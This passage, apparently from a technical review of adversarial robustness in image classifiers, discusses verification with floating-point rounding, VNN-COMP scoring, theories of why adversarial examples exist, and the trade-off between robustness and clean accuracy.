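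An attacker has to design such a network deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and should matter mainly when the proved lead is close to zero. Still, rounding can break even simple properties. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as its input rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. A proof about the program itself would cover such cases, although existing tools for checking software have had mixed results on neural networks.

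Rounding also complicates the judging of VNN-COMP. In earlier years, the organisers accepted errors that exceeded the stated limits by a small amount, so one program could prove a region free of errors while another received credit for an "error" just outside it. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on it themselves with fixed software. If the output misses the condition for an error by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another program's proof.

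Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT, counting both false proofs and false reports of errors. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another program finds an error in the same region. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, and received full points because nobody found an error in any of them. It had given ten wrong answers on other tests, so those 200 proofs deserve some caution. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

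### The debate over norm-ball certificates

Mangal and colleagues defend certification mainly as a way to end the cycle in which one group publishes a defence and another breaks it, since no future attack can overturn a sound proof about a region. They concede that its practical impact is so far unclear, because developers knowingly deploy vulnerable classifiers and few adopt certified defences.

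Critics object that the proofs cover the wrong region. Gilmer and colleagues object to norm balls because real attackers needn't stay inside them, and this applies to proofs as much as to attacks. A network can even make a mistake inside its certified region, as the certified MNIST network did when it kept its answer after people had changed theirs. Mangal and colleagues, however, see norm-ball robustness as a foundation for other kinds of robustness, and cite early evidence that a more robust vision component can make a whole system provably safer.

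A certificate at a test point also gives no guarantee for the next picture. Mangal and colleagues point out that a system can run the verifier on each new picture, without knowing the correct label, and decline to answer if the proof fails. But a check that may take 1,000 seconds is too slow for a moving car, and at 8/255 the student network of Melis and colleagues could give a certified, correct answer for only about 36% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Lipschitz bounds make the check almost instant, which is one reason Mangal and colleagues consider them the most promising approach.

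The two sides also disagree about whether certification must reduce accuracy. Building on Yang and colleagues' separation argument, Mangal and colleagues maintain that a classifier can in theory be accurate, robust and easy to certify if the classes are far enough apart. Existing networks are a long way from this. The student's clean accuracy was 9 points lower than its teacher's at 2/255 and 20 points lower at 8/255. On these figures, certificates are a reasonable choice against very small perturbations, but at 8/255, the customary CIFAR-10 radius, they reduce accuracy by more than most developers would accept.

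Verifiers can also handle regions other than norm balls, which weakens the objection that they prove the wrong thing. In one VNN-COMP test, the region contains slanted versions of an MNIST digit that an image generator produced, and six verifiers solved all 72 cases. Another test covers every picture a camera could take while moving slightly through a room. The best verifiers solved 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

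## Why errors lie so close to ordinary images

Attacks can find an error very close to almost any picture that an ordinary network labels correctly, while much larger random changes usually do not change the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a decision boundary that is far from the picture in most directions but very near in a few. Researchers have proposed several causes, but none accounts for all the evidence.

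### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute errors close to ordinary images to networks behaving almost linearly. In a linear classifier, tiny changes to every pixel can add up to a large change in the score, which grows with the number of pixels. Neural networks aren't linear overall, but developers build them from parts such as ReLUs, which are linear over wide ranges and therefore make the networks easier to train.

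If this is right, simple linear classifiers should be vulnerable too. One that separated MNIST 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits altered by a one-step attack with a radius of 0.25. The theory also explains why training on random noise gives little protection, since random changes mostly cancel out. A network trained with random changes to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, only slightly fewer than an ordinary network. Classifiers trained for the same task should also end up with similar weights, which would explain why several of them often misclassify the same altered picture.

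*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the main assumption of the linear explanation. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and the paper found that a picture and its adversarial example usually lie on different pieces. A line in the attack's direction also crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, so a network can stay nearly linear across many of them. However, networks are not exactly linear within the region, since PGD finds errors that the one-step attack misses.

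Linearity also can't be the whole cause. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), the linearity theory predicts that all linear classifiers are vulnerable. Yet a linear classifier that relies on one strongly predictive input can withstand small changes. Something else must cause training to put weight on many inputs that a small change can overwhelm.

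*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) suggests that the classifier's boundary tilts in directions in which the training images hardly vary. Suppose the first value of every input, x₁, is +1 or −1 and gives its class, while the second, x₂, is near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The score x₁ + 100x₂ classifies essentially all of these inputs correctly, because 100x₂ is usually between −0.2 and 0.2. But its boundary passes within 0.01 of the point (1, 0), whereas the boundary of a classifier that used only x₁ would be at a distance of 1. Both classifiers fit the data, so ordinary training does little to favor the one with the more distant boundary.

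### Small error rates in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, argue that a tiny error rate can be enough to put an error near most points. They trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, a task that Jacobsen and colleagues later adapted. One network was trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from its starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

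The reason is a property of spheres. The errors are as far as possible from a typical point when they form a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a latitude of about 79 degrees, far from most places. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, and a 1% cap starts at about 6 degrees. For a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

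Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the function used in randomized smoothing. With n = 500, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. Reducing the error rate 100,000-fold therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and their average distances were all close to this limit.

The limit doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. One of the three designs squares the values in its hidden layer, so its boundary is an ellipsoid defined by 500 numbers. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 are between 0.59 and 1, and the network met this condition when it had enough training data. When it had only a million training points, 325 of the numbers were outside the range, but the network still made no errors in random tests because the numbers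 that were too high and too low balanced out at typical points. An attacker can still find errors by moving along the directions where the numbers are wrong. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another nearly perfect classifier for the spheres, which also withstands attacks.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasize instead that natural images vary in far fewer ways than pixel space allows, so an attacker has many directions that lead away from the training data. This may explain many errors, but not those on the spheres, where the attack stayed within the set the training points came from.

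*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument from spheres to other kinds of data and to boundaries of any shape, provided that each class takes up enough of the space. Real pictures may not meet this condition. In MNIST, much of the variation lies along a few directions. Gilmer and colleagues used one of these directions to construct a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow a network with about the same accuracy to have its errors five times as far away.

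### Errors in noisy pictures

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply a similar argument to real pictures. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a picture many times and measure the share μ of the noisy copies that the network gets wrong. As in randomized smoothing, a flat decision boundary would put the nearest error at an L2 distance of

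d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this strength has a typical L2 size of 5.54, about 24 times as large. A network that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred should therefore have an error well within the usual L2 radius of 0.5. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, the network could fail on only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors PGD could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most test points were close to the predicted line. For one photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.25, and PGD found one at 0.19. The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

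The theory connects nearby errors with errors on noisy images, but doesn't explain why networks make errors on noisy images in the first place. One known exception is the MNIST network that Mądry's team trained, which was more robust to small perturbations than an ordinary network but no better on noisy images. Ford and colleagues explain that its decision boundary isn't flat enough for the formula to apply.

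Testing on noisy images is also a quick way to check new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had only hidden their gradients, and none improved accuracy on noisy images.

### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations work by changing patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

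E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over labelled pictures. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation r in the search region for each picture:

E[min over r of y · f(x + r)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it makes no distinction between the two kinds.

To find out whether real datasets contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels look wrong:

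1. Take a training picture, such as one of a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the picture slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Put the perturbed picture into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a second network on this set, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
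|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, same new label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the second network got 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right, when guessing would give 10%. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. So the second network must have learned something about real cats from perturbations added to pictures of other things, which would be impossible if the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network.

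In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training data. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced internal values in a robust network similar to those of the training picture. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new pictures had good robust accuracy on the original test set, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

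Shared features would also explain why the same adversarial examples fool several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

Critics have found limits to this explanation. Gabriel Goh showed that a small part of the accuracy with random labels could come from robust features, because the perturbations change these slightly too. This effect can't explain the result in the last row, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and can't be used to train a new network to classify real pictures. Some errors are therefore flaws in one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features aren't the only cause.

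People may be able to notice some of these patterns even if they don't normally use them to recognise objects. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed how a computer would label adversarial images. For most of the images, they chose the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

### How much of pixel space a class fills

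Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider the set of all possible inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence, including inputs far from any real picture. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%. For an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise.

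They measure the dimension of the set from the way the samples vary. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one of the principal directions, which are perpendicular to each other. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If the variances are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, it is only 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

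A second method estimates dimension by comparing the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances become more alike as the dimension rises. The method underestimates high dimensions when samples are limited.

| Set of CIFAR-10 inputs, one class | Participation ratio | Neighbour method |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
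| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

These pictures have 3,072 pixel dimensions, and the ordinary network's set extends in nearly all of them. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, gave much the same result for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

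The set of natural pictures only approximates the set of images that people can recognise. A photograph of a cat with faint noise still looks like a cat to a person, whichever of the 3,072 directions the noise takes. The set of inputs that people would call cats therefore also extends in every direction, though only a short way in most of them.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a high-dimensional set is close to everything. They model it as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a pixel space with D dimensions. The expected squared L2 distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

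(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's width.

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these directions, the squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. In the CIFAR-10 version, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still far more than the usual L2 radius of 0.5. The model therefore shows why dimension could matter but doesn't explain why errors are as close as they are.

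Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class sets, and the search went further from random noise to reach them. The squared distance ranged from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. For trucks, searches that started from photographs of other classes gave similar, slightly shorter distances. Some samples from the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer.

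These results are correlations. Nobody trained a network to have lower-dimensional class sets and then checked whether it became more robust. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension as a side effect of pushing errors away from images.

The link between dimension and distance may also come partly from the sampling method. Random noise varies about equally in every direction. If a tiny change to the noise makes a network confident, the samples are still almost pure noise, so they have both a short distance and a high dimension. If a larger change is needed, the distance is longer and the dimension can be lower.

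A network might be fully robust even if its class sets have many more dimensions than natural pictures, although Salvatore and colleagues conclude that it can't be. The nearest-picture classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof labels every possible input, including noise, so at least some of its class sets must be high-dimensional. Yet it makes no errors near natural pictures if the classes are far enough apart.

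### Where the explanations agree and differ

The main explanations are often compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial data, for example, near-linearity explains how small changes to the weak features add up, and the features' usefulness explains why a classifier gives them any weight.

The explanations make different predictions about whether networks share errors. The geometric argument implies that a network with some errors will have one near most points, but not that another network will make the same one. Similar weights or shared features would lead to shared errors, which experiments do find. Only the explanation based on features predicts that a network can learn to recognise real cats from perturbed pictures of dogs.

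The explanations also suggest different remedies. On the spheres, a network has to make far fewer errors to move them substantially further away. If non-robust features are the cause, developers have to stop networks from using them, even though these features help on ordinary pictures. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, training that directly shrinks the class sets should improve robustness, even without adversarial examples.

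### The cost in clean accuracy

On the spheres, greater accuracy and greater robustness go together. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that they can also conflict. They use data like Tramèr and Boneh's, with a strong feature that matches the label with probability p = 0.95 and weak features that an L∞ attacker can make look like those of the other class. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is then at most

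δ × p/(1 − p) = 19δ.

A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. After the attack, a +1 input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an unaltered −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. These −1 inputs make up 5% of their class, so a classifier with a 1% error rate in each class must correctly label at least four-fifths of them −1. It therefore mislabels at least four-fifths of those attacked +1 inputs as −1.

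A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. The conflict comes from the data distribution, so more training data can't remove it.

Yang and colleagues replied that the classes in this example overlap, unlike those in the standard image datasets. Ilyas and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the Tsipras paper, describe similar data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Ordinary training on that data finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust, while adversarial training finds the one that is both. The existence of non-robust features therefore doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy.

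Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, since people seem to be both accurate and robust. They point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle patterns that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may rely on these patterns and lose accuracy when adversarial training stops them from using them. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when training images were scarce but reduced it when the full dataset was used.

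Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but whose search region contains a version it misclassifies. Bartoldson's CIFAR-10 network has a clean error of 6.3% and a boundary error of 20.0%, for a total robust error of 26.3%. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, penalises the network when its outputs for a picture and a perturbed copy differ. Developers can strengthen the penalty to reduce boundary error, but this usually lowers clean accuracy.

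Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of ordinary ones. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust networks scored on average. A "matched" network has the same design or, if Bunzel found no published score for that design, a similar one.

| Test | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Below the best ordinary network | Below a matched network | Below a matched network, same design only |
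|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary network exaggerates how much robustness lowers a network's score, because the best ordinary network often has a better design. The last column is fairer, but it covers only 90 of the 186 networks. Bunzel also took the ordinary networks' scores from earlier publications instead of training them alongside the robust ones, so differences in training methods and data may explain part of the gap. A few robust networks outscored the ordinary networks they were matched with, by at most 0.4 points.

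On ImageNet, the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed. The average for robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. The most robust networks also tend to be more accurate on clean images than the rest of the robust networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten with the highest robust accuracy average 93.7% on clean images, about six points above the average for all 98. Better designs, more data and improved training can therefore raise both clean and robust accuracy, even though adversarial training still usually lowers a network's clean accuracy somewhat.
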